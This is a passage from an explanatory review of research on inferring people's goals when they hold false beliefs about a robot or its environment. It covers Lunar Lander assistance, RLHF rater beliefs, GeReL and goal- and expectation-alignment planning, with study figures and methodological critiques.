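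These simulated users acted almost optimally given their own beliefs, as the method assumes. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm works when that assumption holds, but they don't show whether people behave that way.

### Landing a spacecraft

The researchers asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires two side thrusters and a main engine to land between two flags without crashing or flying out of bounds. There were nine tasks, each with the flags in a different place. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, and the order varied between participants.

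Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, control the game's physics. The researchers drew 100 random combinations of these settings and fitted a probability that each one described what players believed. Game speed mattered far more than the other settings. The players' actions made the most sense in a game that ran more slowly than the real one, with weaker forces and gentler motion. This fits the researchers' observation that players seemed to underestimate gravity and often hit the ground.

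With assistance, participants landed successfully much more often (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed much less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). They also rated statements about the game from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
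| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |

The two ratings about actions are the most telling. The system was overriding people's buttons, yet they felt much more strongly that it was doing what they meant. (The smaller difference, for "My actions were carried out", was not statistically significant.)

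The model used to assist each participant was fitted to earlier participants' unassisted play. The researchers got the same result when they refitted the model to each participant's own play. If the model does describe beliefs, this belief is common enough that a system can learn it from some people and apply it to others.

It is harder to say whether the model describes what players believe. Researchers can't observe a player's expectations directly, so Reddy and colleagues take the success of the assistance as evidence that the model is accurate. But the assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and players switched between actions 84 times a minute with it, against 18 without. A slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes, and the study had no condition that only slowed the craft. Players who understood the physics but reacted too slowly might also look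 as if they believed in a slower game. Reddy and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full one takes too much thought.

For steadying a spacecraft, it doesn't matter which explanation is right. It does matter when the same player writes a reward or gives an instruction without time pressure. If players believe the game is slower than it is, an agent should interpret their rewards using that belief. If they know the physics and just can't keep up, the agent should use the true dynamics, because the model it learned from their play would mislead it.

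### Known goals and known physics

The method relies on the person pursuing exactly the reward the researchers wrote for the training tasks. In Lunar Lander, that reward penalised speed and tilt, and the researchers gave participants the rules. A participant who didn't mind coming in fast would have looked like one who expected the craft to fall slowly, because the algorithm can only model a departure from the assigned reward as a false belief or as noise.

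In principle the method can run without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the right beliefs too hard to learn. In their reward-learning experiment, estimating rewards and beliefs together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) recovers both at once, but from simulated agents.

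The method also needs the real dynamics, which the researchers assume the system knows or learns separately. Newer methods often don't need an explicit model of the dynamics, but this does not help with false beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe estimators that work directly from recorded transitions. One was applied to readers of serial fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. That decision depends heavily on what they expect from the next episode, and it isn't clear how to estimate this expectation. The estimator instead uses what the next episode actually contained. That is reasonable for readers who guess well, but for readers with false beliefs it is the same mistake as assuming that the designer knew the wiring.

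Scale is also a limit. In the continuous tasks, the believed dynamics had at most seven parameters, and Reddy and colleagues expect larger models to need stronger remedies than extra tasks and the prior they used.

### Players who are still learning

The method assumes that a person's beliefs are fixed. Reddy and colleagues defend this assumption for people who have had some practice with a system and still find it unintuitive. Unassisted players gave a low rating to "I improved over time", which supports the assumption somewhat, at least over 45 rounds, though it would be less safe over weeks.

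In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) treat a person's beliefs about the robot as changing with each observation, and train a neural network to predict the change. The training criterion is still the probability of the person's actions, but each action now depends on what the person believed at that moment. Computing the person's policy would normally require solving a new planning problem at every step, so they approximate the dynamics as linear and the reward as quadratic, which gives the policy as a formula.

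A robot with such a model can also speed up people's learning. In their user study, people used hand gestures to steer a robot arm around four points on a table, while the software made the arm drift to one side. The researchers fitted the model to 12 people and tested it on 10 others. The arm's movement was an equal mix of the person's command and the robot's, and the robot chose its command to correct the person's beliefs while interfering as little as possible. At first it exaggerated the drift to make it easier to notice. People's commands were closer to optimal with this teaching than when they practised alone (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001), but they did not feel that they had performed better or understood the robot better. The model describes an average learner. If people have another bias, such as short-sighted planning, the network will model it as part of their beliefs, and the robot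 may influence them in unintended ways.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) infer an agent's goals from how its policy changes as it improves. If the agent adjusts its policy in proportion to the rewards it receives, an observer can infer those rewards from the difference between its earlier and later policies. The observer can't see the policies, so it groups successive attempts and estimates one policy from each group. Larger groups supply more data but mix attempts made under different policies. The method assumes a particular learning rule with a small, known learning rate, and the researchers tested it on simulated motion planning, with no human learners.

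In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) work out what an observer can infer under weaker assumptions. They point out that earlier methods, including Reddy and colleagues', hold the person's policy fixed. If the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero, the observer can learn which option is best but nothing reliable about the rest. A learner who always picks the same option might value only that option or value all of them equally.

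The observer can learn more if the learner is noisily rational and their estimates of the options' values approach the truth. The observer can then count how often the learner chooses each option and invert the noisy-rationality formula to recover the values, up to a constant. Early, mistaken choices distort the count, but their influence fades as the learner makes more choices.

That guarantee depends on the learner's errors fading over time, which some false beliefs prevent. Tian and colleagues' participants saw the arm drift whenever they moved it, so each movement gave them evidence that they were wrong. Alice gets no such evidence about the ford, because her belief keeps her on the bridge.

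## People who rate a robot they misunderstand

Reddy and colleagues could learn what players believed because they knew what the players wanted. A robot that learns from a person's ratings usually knows neither the person's goal nor their beliefs. If Alice gives a low score to a robot that drives through the ford, the robot has to work out her goal and her belief together. Inferring both is only worthwhile if beliefs change the feedback people give, which most researchers took for granted until recently.

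### Planning a route for an elf

*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 211 participants planned routes for an elf named Elfie, who had to cross a grid to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. All participants had the same goal, but the researchers varied what they believed about the ground. Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn from watching her slip or succeed.

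The researchers randomly assigned each participant to maps that showed either dry grass or ice, and later to one of two texts. The safe text described stable ground and completely safe cliff edges. The danger text described extremely slippery tiles that sloped towards the cliffs, so Elfie might slip off an edge. Neither text recommended a route, because the researchers didn't want participants simply to follow orders. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely Elfie was to slip on a plan that ran beside the cliffs.

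They then gave feedback in three games. In one, they chose between two plans for the same map, one suited to stable ground and the other to slippery ground. In another, they corrected a plan by dragging points on it. In the third, a variation on an off switch, they placed obstacles that stopped Elfie and made her replan from there. The researchers scored the resulting paths higher the closer they came to good paths for slippery ground and the farther they stayed from good paths for stable ground, so a higher score means more cautious feedback.

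Mediation analysis splits the text's effect on feedback into an indirect effect, which runs through perceived risk, and a direct effect, which remains with perceived risk held constant. The indirect effect is the text's effect on perceived risk multiplied by the effect of perceived risk on feedback. The estimates below compare the safe text with the danger text, in standard deviations, and control for participants' beliefs and behaviour before reading.

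| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the safe text on perceived risk | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Effect of perceived risk on cautious feedback | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Indirect effect (95% interval) | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.29) | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) |
| Direct effect | −0.48 (p = 0.021) | −0.66 (p < 0.001) |

Neither interval for the indirect effect includes zero. On these figures, perceived risk accounts for a little over half of the text's total effect on the grass maps and about a third on the ice maps. Shaheen and colleagues attribute the rest, the direct effect, to pathways that their measure of belief did not capture. A single five-point rating is a crude measure, so some of the direct effect may come from beliefs that it missed. Some may come from participants doing what they thought the text implied they should, despite its neutral wording.

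The trial gives stronger evidence that the texts affected perceived risk and feedback than that perceived risk affected feedback. Because the researchers assigned the texts at random, the texts must have caused the differences in perceived risk and in feedback. They could not assign perceived risk itself. People who read the same text but rated the risk differently may also differ in how cautious they are, and the baseline measures can only partly correct for that.

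The effect of perceived risk did not differ significantly between the three games, although a trial of this size could fail to detect a moderate difference. So a designer can't expect to avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

The researchers computed the paths with rewards that subtract 1 point for each step and 100 for falling into a hole. On slippery ground, Elfie has a one-in-three chance of slipping when she stands beside a hole. Someone who believes the ground is slippery should expect to lose about 33 points on each step along the edge, and should accept a long detour to avoid it. A learner that assumes this person knows the ground is firm could mistake the detour for a dislike of edges, much as the robot mistook Alice's bonus for a wish to keep it dry, and would then avoid even safe edges. The trial measured the cause of this error but not its size, because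 it didn't train a learner on the feedback.

The participants were mostly undergraduates at one university, with an average age of 20. The two texts differed as much as possible, while people's real misconceptions are often subtler. The researchers also point out that watching Elfie move might have corrected a false belief, though not for a user as cautious as Alice, who never lets her robot try the ford.

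### What raters think the robot can do

A rater who understands the environment perfectly can still be wrong about the robot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically compare clips of behaviour, and the agent trains on their choices. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly after training will prefer the clip of the cliff road. If the trained car is less steady than the car in the clip, that preference may lead it to drive off the cliff.

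Their model of the rater uses the advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. The rater is noisily rational, and so is more likely to choose whichever of two clips has the higher discounted sum of advantages.

Dandekar and colleagues compute the advantages for the agent the rater imagines, whereas an earlier model computed them for an agent that acts optimally. They also define the best belief for a rater to hold as one that leads to the best policy that training on the given clips can produce. If the agent can't learn to drive perfectly, it is usually not best for the rater to believe that it will.

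They then bound the damage from a different belief. Suppose the rater's estimate of Q is wrong by δ for one action in one state. Then the trained policy's expected return falls short of the best achievable by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

An error of δ can only reverse the rater's choice between two actions whose values differ by at most δ, so the agent loses at most δ each time it takes the wrong one. If it did so at every step, its discounted losses would total at most δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that is ten times the original error. If the rater is wrong in several places, δ is the largest error. A more precise bound weights each error by how often the agent visits the state, so a mistake about a rarely visited state adds little to the total loss.

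The proof assumes that raters compare single steps and make no random errors, and that the agent stores a separate choice for every state and obeys every preference. A neural network does not meet the assumptions about the agent, because changing its behaviour in one state can change it in others. The researchers leave that case to future work.

In a simulation, agents on a grid with cliffs made a random move some fraction of the time. They were trained on preferences from simulated raters, who could be wrong about that fraction. An agent that made no random moves scored 7.92 when the rater knew this and 3.47 when the rater thought half its moves were random. An agent that made half its moves at random scored −7.36 when the rater knew this and −8.45 when the rater thought none were random. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. The exception was the agent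 that made 10% of its moves at random, which scored higher with a rater who assumed it made none (3.11) than with one who knew the truth (1.47). In these runs, greatly underestimating the capable agent's skill lowered its score more than overestimating the clumsier agents' skill lowered theirs.

They ran a human study to test whether such beliefs can be shifted. Participants compared 15 pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car, each pair showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks and evened out the groups, 46 people remained in each. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drives more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a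 Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if one person is picked at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the person who saw the crash is the more cautious one is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other person is. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

The crash video also lowered people's opinion of the car's abilities, judging by their written comments. It may have made them think harder about accidents, which would change how much they valued safety as well as what they believed about the car. The elf trial has less of this problem, because its texts described the ground and did not show anyone falling.

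Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing raters clips of what the current agent does before asking for their preferences. The clips have to be representative, because a developer who left out the failures could use the same method to steer the ratings.

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues had 60 people supervise a robot arm that sorted coloured shapes, and told them to step in whenever they saw fit. The arm headed for the right hole in 25% of trials for some participants and 75% for others. People withheld necessary corrections from the incompetent robot (p < 0.0001) and were more prone to make unnecessary ones to the competent robot (p = 0.017). The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot and so miss some of its errors, and would interrupt the incompetent one needlessly.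 Many learning methods treat a lack of correction as approval, so they would have led the incompetent robot to count some of its mistakes as successes.

### Inferring the goal and the belief from ratings

If feedback depends on both what people want and what they believe, a learner can try to infer both together. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, do this with a method called GeReL (generalised reward learning). In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on hardwood, so it cleans every room except the living room, which has a hardwood floor. Its owner doesn't know this and therefore gives it a low rating.

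GeReL assumes that the rater has a reward function and a set of believed dynamics, B. From these the rater works out how the robot ought to behave, as a policy π that gives a probability to each action. The rater then scores a demonstration by how well its actions match the policy:

expected rating = m · (π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(aₙ | sₙ))^(1/n)

where m is the highest possible rating and n is the number of actions. On a scale up to 5, a robot that takes three actions to which the rater gave a probability of 0.9 can expect a rating of 4.5. If the rater gave one of those actions a probability of only 0.1, the expected rating falls to 2.2. The actual rating varies around this value with Gaussian noise.

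The formula makes the strong assumption that people rate actions by whether they expected them, not by their results. If Alice watched a robot drive safely through the ford, she might well give it a high score and change her mind about the river. GeReL would predict a low score, and it cannot represent a belief that changes during the session.

The method starts with a prior distribution over each unknown. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, with a Gaussian prior on the weights w. The believed dynamics give a probability distribution over next states for every state and action, and each of these has a Dirichlet prior, which is a distribution over distributions. For a robot that may spill its coffee, a Dirichlet prior with counts of 2 for spilling and 8 for not spilling means that the rater probably expects a spill about 20% of the time. Counts of 20 and 80 give the same average,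 but the prior is much more concentrated around it.

Bayes' rule would combine these priors with the ratings, but the result is too complicated to compute. Gong and Zhang therefore use variational inference, which looks for the closest match to the true answer within a simpler family of distributions, q. It chooses the q that maximises

L(q) = E[log p(Γ, Z, w, Θ) − log q(w, Θ)]

where Γ is the ratings, Z the demonstrations, Θ the believed dynamics, and the average runs over values of w and Θ drawn from q. The first term favours goals and beliefs that are plausible under the priors and predict the ratings well. The second favours a spread-out q, which keeps the method from becoming too certain. In practice, the algorithm draws many pairs of goal and belief from q, works out the policy that each pair would lead a rater to expect, and predicts the ratings. It then shifts q towards the pairs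 that predicted well, and repeats.

To make this manageable, Gong and Zhang let q treat the goal and the belief as independent, which discards the connection that the ratings create between them. After Alice's low score, the robot should conclude that she wants it dry or thinks the ford is dangerous. If it gives each explanation an independent probability of 50%, it also gives 25% to neither being true, although the low score is evidence against that. A q of this kind will often concentrate on one explanation and give it more probability than the ratings justify.

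Gong and Zhang acknowledge non-identifiability, the situation in which several pairs of goal and belief explain the ratings equally well, and they accept that learning the dynamics makes it worse. Their priors choose between such pairs without any evidence from the rater. (They argue that a well-known impossibility result about inferring preferences does not apply to them, because they assume they know how the rater plans.)

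Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) made a similar attempt earlier, using demonstrations instead of ratings. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, they set out to estimate the demonstrator's reward, the dynamics the demonstrator believes in and the true dynamics from the same recordings. The action chosen at each step depends on the reward and the believed dynamics, while the state that follows depends only on the true dynamics, so the recordings provide evidence about all three. The method adjusts the three estimates to make the recordings as probable as possible. It gives a single best estimate, whereas GeReL gives a distribution.

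In their experiment, however, Herman and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator knew the true dynamics, which reduced three unknowns to two. Simulated travellers crossed a landscape taken from satellite images, where a move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. Since the travellers knew this, their detours around the forest were evidence that it was hard to cross, even in places none of them had entered. This evidence helped most when there were few demonstrations. If the demonstrator had false beliefs, a robot that made the same assumption would adopt them. A robot that learned about the river from Alice's routes would conclude that the ford was too deep. Herman and colleagues mention that later work could separate the true dynamics from those the demonstrator believes in, perhaps to outperform the demonstrator.

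### A rater who has the controls backwards

Gong and Zhang first tested GeReL on simulated raters in a 7-by-7 grid, with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. One rater believed that the up and down actions were swapped. Another had all four directions mixed up. They compared GeReL with Herman and colleagues' method, which they had adapted to ratings, and with two methods that assume the rater knows the controls: GeReL with the beliefs fixed at the true dynamics, and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for noisy demonstrations. The table gives the distance between each estimate and the truth, so lower is better.

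| Method | Reward, up and down reversed | Beliefs, up and down reversed | Reward, all directions mixed up | Beliefs, all directions mixed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 12.61 | 0.08 |
| Herman and colleagues, adapted | 16.43 | 0.38 | 17.62 | 0.57 |
| GeReL with beliefs fixed | 26.72 | 0.56 | 23.96 | 0.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 23.32 | 0.56 | 28.02 | 0.91 |

When the rater had up and down reversed, the two methods that assumed correct beliefs learned the opposite of what the rater wanted, as the assumed-knowledge agent did with the two switches. If the rater wants the robot at the top of the grid and so rewards "down", these methods infer that the rater wants it at the bottom. They never revise their assumption about the rater's beliefs, so their belief errors of 0.56 and 0.91 only measure how wrong the rater was.

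GeReL can tell the two explanations apart because they predict different ratings at the edges of the grid, even though a rater who understands the controls and wants the robot at the bottom would also reward "down". Suppose the target is in the top left corner. Once the robot is in the top row, the confused rater wants it to go left and sees no point in pressing "down", which they think would push it against the wall. A rater who understood the controls and wanted the robot in the bottom left corner would still reward "down" there. Ratings from many different places can therefore separate a false belief from an unusual goal, much as in Reddy and colleagues' second task.

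The test was favourable to GeReL. The simulated raters scored behaviour by their own reward and beliefs with Gaussian noise, as the method assumes. The true reward was also very simple to learn, since it was a weighted sum of how close the robot was to the two special corners. Gong and Zhang blame the adapted method's weaker result on its use of the soft Bellman equation, which smooths out differences in reward. The adapted method still recovered the right pattern of rewards and, like GeReL, had an advantage over the other two methods because it allowed for the rater being wrong.

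### The robot that fetches coffee

They then tested the method on people. A robot had to buy a cup of coffee and bring it to someone's office. When it rained, the robot could use an umbrella to stay dry, but it might then spill the coffee. One group of participants watched a humanoid robot do this, and another watched a wheeled one. Both groups saw the same seven demonstrations, a number kept small so that they would learn little from watching. In the true model, the humanoid was *less* likely than the wheeled robot to spill coffee while holding an umbrella.

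Gong and Zhang recruited 20 people online for each group and kept 12, after removing those who failed a check or finished in under three minutes. Before the demonstrations, participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Wheeled robot | Humanoid | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill with the umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

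People wrongly expected more spills from the humanoid, and they also cared more about keeping it dry. GeReL inferred both differences in the right direction from the ratings. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred that they cared more about keeping the *wheeled* robot dry.

An invented example shows how that reversal can happen. Suppose a spilled coffee loses 10 points, and keeping the robot dry is worth 6 points to people who see the humanoid and 4 to people who see the wheeled robot. The first group believes the umbrella adds a 40% chance of a spill, and the second believes it adds 20%. In the rain, both groups then think the umbrella is worth 2 points overall (6 − 4 and 4 − 2), so they rate its use the same. But suppose the true figures are 10% for the humanoid and 50% for the wheeled robot. A learner that assumes people know this will calculate that dryness is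 worth 3 points for the humanoid (2 + 1) and 7 for the wheeled robot (2 + 5). The learner gets the order backwards, although nothing is wrong with the ratings or the arithmetic.

Ratings from rainy days alone could not correct this, because someone who values dryness highly and strongly fears spills would give the same ratings as someone who cares little about either. Ratings from sunny days are more informative. An umbrella can't keep the robot any drier in the sun, so a low rating for carrying one suggests that the rater fears a spill. Participants did give the humanoid low ratings when it took an umbrella on a sunny day, though they may also just have thought it looked silly.

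With 12 people in each group, the study is too small to show how common or how large such beliefs are. The two p-values are close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and neither would meet the threshold of 0.025 that a standard correction for two tests requires. The test of GeReL was also coarse, because GeReL only had to get the direction of two differences right, which random guessing would do one time in four.

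The more serious difficulty is that the robot's appearance changed people's stated preferences as well as their beliefs. The elf trial changed what people believed but kept the goal fixed, so a change in feedback could not come from a change in the goal. In the coffee study, people who saw the humanoid rated it differently for at least two reasons, and the only record of what they wanted is their answer to one question. Even that answer may partly reflect a belief. Someone who says they care about a humanoid getting wet may feel sorry for it, or may think that rain would damage it more than it would damage a wheeled robot.

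A robot's appearance might also affect ratings, regardless of what people believe the robot can do. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, asked 14 people to judge recordings of a robot arm with either a cute face or a plainer one. People gave the cute robot 2.65 positive responses for every negative one, and the plainer robot 1.71. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061), so it justifies caution but does not establish an effect. If the effect is real, GeReL cannot account for it separately, because the method can only explain a rating as a goal, a belief or noise. Gong and Zhang normalised each person's ratings, which may remove a general tendency to be generous but not a tendency to forgive a likeable robot's failures.

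The coffee study shows, with ratings from real people, that inferring people's beliefs instead of assuming they are correct can reverse a conclusion about what those people want. It gives much weaker evidence that GeReL's conclusion was right. A stronger test would combine the two designs by giving raters a goal and a false belief chosen by the researchers, then checking whether the method recovered both.

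### Comparing clips that end in the same place

A learner that only needs the goal may not have to work out the dynamics a person believes in. Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring each clip by

Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

The sum is the reward collected during the clip, and V(s_T) is how well the person thinks things will go from the state where the clip ends. The learner fits r and V together to the person's choices and then uses only r. In the grid with the treasure, the person who thinks the robot can leave by the left edge and reappear on the right gives the left edge a high V, because it seems close to the treasure. The false belief changes V, but r still rewards only the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works when the person's preferences fit some reward function and the person chooses between clips according to how they imagine the future, even if they imagine it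 incorrectly.

One test of the method used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 choices between short clips to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was even slower when the person's expectations about the future varied more from place to place.

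Choosing two clips that end in the same state helps with this. V is then the same for both and cancels out, so the person's expectations about what happens next can't influence the choice. In the simulations, this made learning faster, especially where those expectations had slowed it down. The learner still can't find out *why* the person is mistaken, because V represents how promising each state seems to the person, not what they think each action does. It could therefore serve Alice's goal without being able to tell her that she was wrong about the ford.

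The cancellation also depends on people judging what they see in the clip. Elfie's two plans both led to the cookie, but nobody had carried them out, so participants had to imagine whether she would slip on the way.

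## A user who thinks the robot can climb a ladder

Users sometimes tell a robot how to do a job as well as what they want, and their instructions can rest on false beliefs about the robot. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot's shortest plan uses the nearest leaves, the poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The user wants good leaves but doesn't say so. They give the robot a plan to fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take down the good leaves and make the tea. They don't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

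The robot can't carry out this plan, but it can learn from it. If it knows what the user believes, it can simulate the plan in a model of the world where climbing works and see how the kitchen would look at the end. The simulated kitchen would contain tea made from good leaves and, next to the cupboard, the ladder the robot had climbed. If the plan would satisfy the user in the world they imagine, that final state includes everything they want. The robot then has to find out which parts of it matter to them and achieve those in a way it can carry out.

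### From a plan to a list of possible goals

In this kind of planning, a state is a set of facts, such as "the tea is ready". Each action has preconditions and makes some facts true and others false. T(π, I, D) is the state that results from carrying out plan π from starting state I when actions work as described in D. The superscript H marks what the human believes, and R marks the robot's model. The stated goal Gᴴ contains only the tea, while the full goal G* also contains the good leaves.

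Mechergui and Sreedharan call Gᴴ misaligned if there is a plan π for which

T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊇ Gᴴ but T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊉ G*

In other words, the robot could do what the user said without giving them what they want. One such plan is enough, even if the robot would never choose it. The definition doesn't mention the user's beliefs, so it also covers someone who simply forgot to mention the leaves. The beliefs matter when the robot tries to work out G* from the user's plan πᴴ:

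Gᴴ ⊆ G* ⊆ T(πᴴ, Iᴴ, Dᴴ)

Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the user cares only about the final state. A wish about how the robot gets there can still be written as a fact in that state, such as "the robot climbed the ladder".

Asking "Are you sure that's all you need?" is unlikely to reveal G*, because people leave out things they can't imagine being otherwise. For example, people don't think to ask for tea made with water, but they can easily answer "Would you mind if the tea was not made with water?" The robot therefore asks about one fact at a time.

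The robot first checks whether it can achieve the stated goal, and gives up if it can't. It then checks whether it can reproduce the whole expected end state. If it can, it does so without asking the user anything, because a state that contains every possible goal must contain the real one. Otherwise it ranks the remaining facts and asks about them in order. It stops if the user requires something it can't achieve, or once it finds a plan that achieves everything the user has confirmed and everything it hasn't yet asked about.

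The ranking uses noisy rationality to estimate how likely each fact f is to be part of the goal:

p(f ∈ G*) ∝ exp(−β · |C(πᴴ) − C(π_f)|)

C counts the actions in a plan, and π_f is the shortest plan in the believed model that achieves both the stated goal and f. A fact is more likely to be part of the goal if wanting it would explain the length of the user's plan. The user's plan has five steps, but making tea from the poor leaves would have taken only two. Wanting good leaves explains all five steps, so with β = 1 that fact gets a weight of 1. Wanting the ladder next to the cupboard explains only four, so that fact gets a weight of 0.37. But wanting the robot to *climb* the ladder also explains all five. The robot can't tell from a plan's length whether a fact is a goal or a step the goal requires, so it has to ask.

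The algorithm then scores each question by how far the answer is likely to settle whether the robot can do the job:

V(f) = p · V(f ∈ G*) + (1 − p) · V(f ∉ G*)

If the robot can't achieve f, a "yes" settles the matter and V(f ∈ G*) is 1. Otherwise, the algorithm estimates both values from the chance that the facts the robot can't achieve are part of the goal.

In the tea example, the only fact the robot can't achieve is having climbed the ladder, so one question would be enough. But over ten runs, the algorithm used 4.2 questions on average and as many as 8. Tied scores may explain the extra questions. If the weights are used directly as probabilities, climbing has a probability of 1, so every fact scores 1 and the question about the ladder can come anywhere in the order.

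### How many questions the robot needs

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether the robot can achieve the full goal with a given number of questions, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Their proof starts with an ordinary planning problem and adds a user who believes in, and plans to take, a magic action that achieves the goal in one step. Even if the robot can ask about every fact, it still has to decide whether a real plan exists, which is the original problem. The difficulty in this proof therefore comes from planning, and would remain even if the robot understood the user perfectly.

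They tested the algorithm on 25 problems from planning competitions, five from each of five domains. They deleted one fact from each goal and made the user's model by randomly deleting preconditions and negative effects from the robot's actions. Actions look easier without those preconditions and effects, so every simulated user overestimated the robot, as the tea drinker does, and the tests didn't cover users like Alice, who thinks her robot can't cross the ford.

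In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot could reproduce the whole expected end state and asked nothing. These 13 problems accounted for about 85% of the questions it avoided, so most of the benefit came from checking the whole end state first rather than from ranking the questions. In eight of the other 12, the robot asked about more than 80% of the candidate facts, and in one with a planetary rover it asked an average of 29.3 questions out of a possible 55, which is more than most people would answer before a robot started work.

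### From a reward to a list of expectations

Many designers supply a reward function and no plan. Mechergui and Sreedharan's *Expectation Alignment* presents a framework for working out what the designer must have expected the robot to do when they wrote the reward function. The framework describes behaviour by how often a policy visits each state s, called the occupancy frequency x(s). A visit after t steps counts as γᵗ, so later visits count for less. An expectation sets a condition on the frequency for a set of states. For example, x(s) = 0 means the robot should avoid s, and x(s) > 0 means it should visit s. The designer's expectation set is the full list of these conditions.

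Mechergui and Sreedharan don't assume people have such lists in their heads. They say people wouldn't write one out because a reward is often much shorter than a list, and because people would leave out anything they think impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table.

A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy the designer thinks the robot might choose would meet all the expectations in the designer's believed model. A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot's model breaks an expectation in that model, even if a good policy is equally optimal. The robot should look for an expectation-aligned policy, which meets every expectation in its own model, or recognise that none exists.

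Their algorithm handles states to avoid and states to visit. It assumes that the designer expects the robot to follow some optimal policy. If an optimal policy in the believed model visits a state, the designer can't have meant to forbid that state, since they accepted a reward that might send the robot there. If an optimal policy misses a state, the designer can't have required it. The robot can therefore make two lists:

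- states that *no* optimal policy visits, which may be forbidden
- states that *every* optimal policy visits, which may be required

It does this with linear programs, which find the best values for a set of unknowns under linear constraints. The unknowns are x(s, a), the frequency with which the robot takes action a in state s. They have to satisfy

Σₐ x(s, a) = δ(s, s₀) + γ · Σ x(s′, a′) · B(s′, a′, s)

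Σ x(s, a) · R(s, a) = V*

The first line sets visits to s equal to δ, which is 1 if the robot starts there and 0 otherwise, plus discounted arrivals from elsewhere. The second allows only policies that earn the best possible total, V*. To check whether a state may be forbidden, the robot looks for the solution that visits it most. If even that solution never visits the state, the robot lists the state as possibly forbidden. To check whether a state may be required, the robot adds the constraint x(s) = 0. If no solution is left, every optimal policy visits the state.

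### The stairs and the lift

Suppose a robot in a hall has to take a parcel to a study upstairs. The user believes the robot can climb the stairs and would get stuck in the lift, which they think is broken. In fact, the robot can't climb stairs and the lift works. The reward is 1 for each time step the robot spends in the study, with γ = 0.9.

| State | In the believed model | In the true model | List |
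|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | start | start | may be required |
| Stairs | lead to the study | out of reach | may be required |
| Lift | robot gets stuck | leads to the study | may be forbidden |
| Study | final stop | final stop | may be required |

In the believed model, the best policy takes the stairs and earns 8.1. Entering the lift would earn nothing, so no optimal policy does so, and without the stairs no policy reaches the study. The robot now has to find a policy in the *true* model that visits the three states on one list and avoids the lift. It gives each listed state a variable d(s) ≥ 0 that measures how badly a policy fails there, and minimises the sum of these variables subject to

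x(s) − d(s) = 0 for states that may be forbidden

x(s) + d(s) ≥ 0 for states that may be required

If any d(s) is above zero in the best solution, the robot asks about that state.

The second constraint can't be right as printed. Frequencies are never negative, so every policy meets it, including one that never visits the state. A robot that stayed in the hall forever, without asking or delivering anything, would satisfy both constraints with every d(s) at zero. *Expectation Alignment* prints the same "at least 0" for states that the user has confirmed as required. Both constraints need a small positive threshold.

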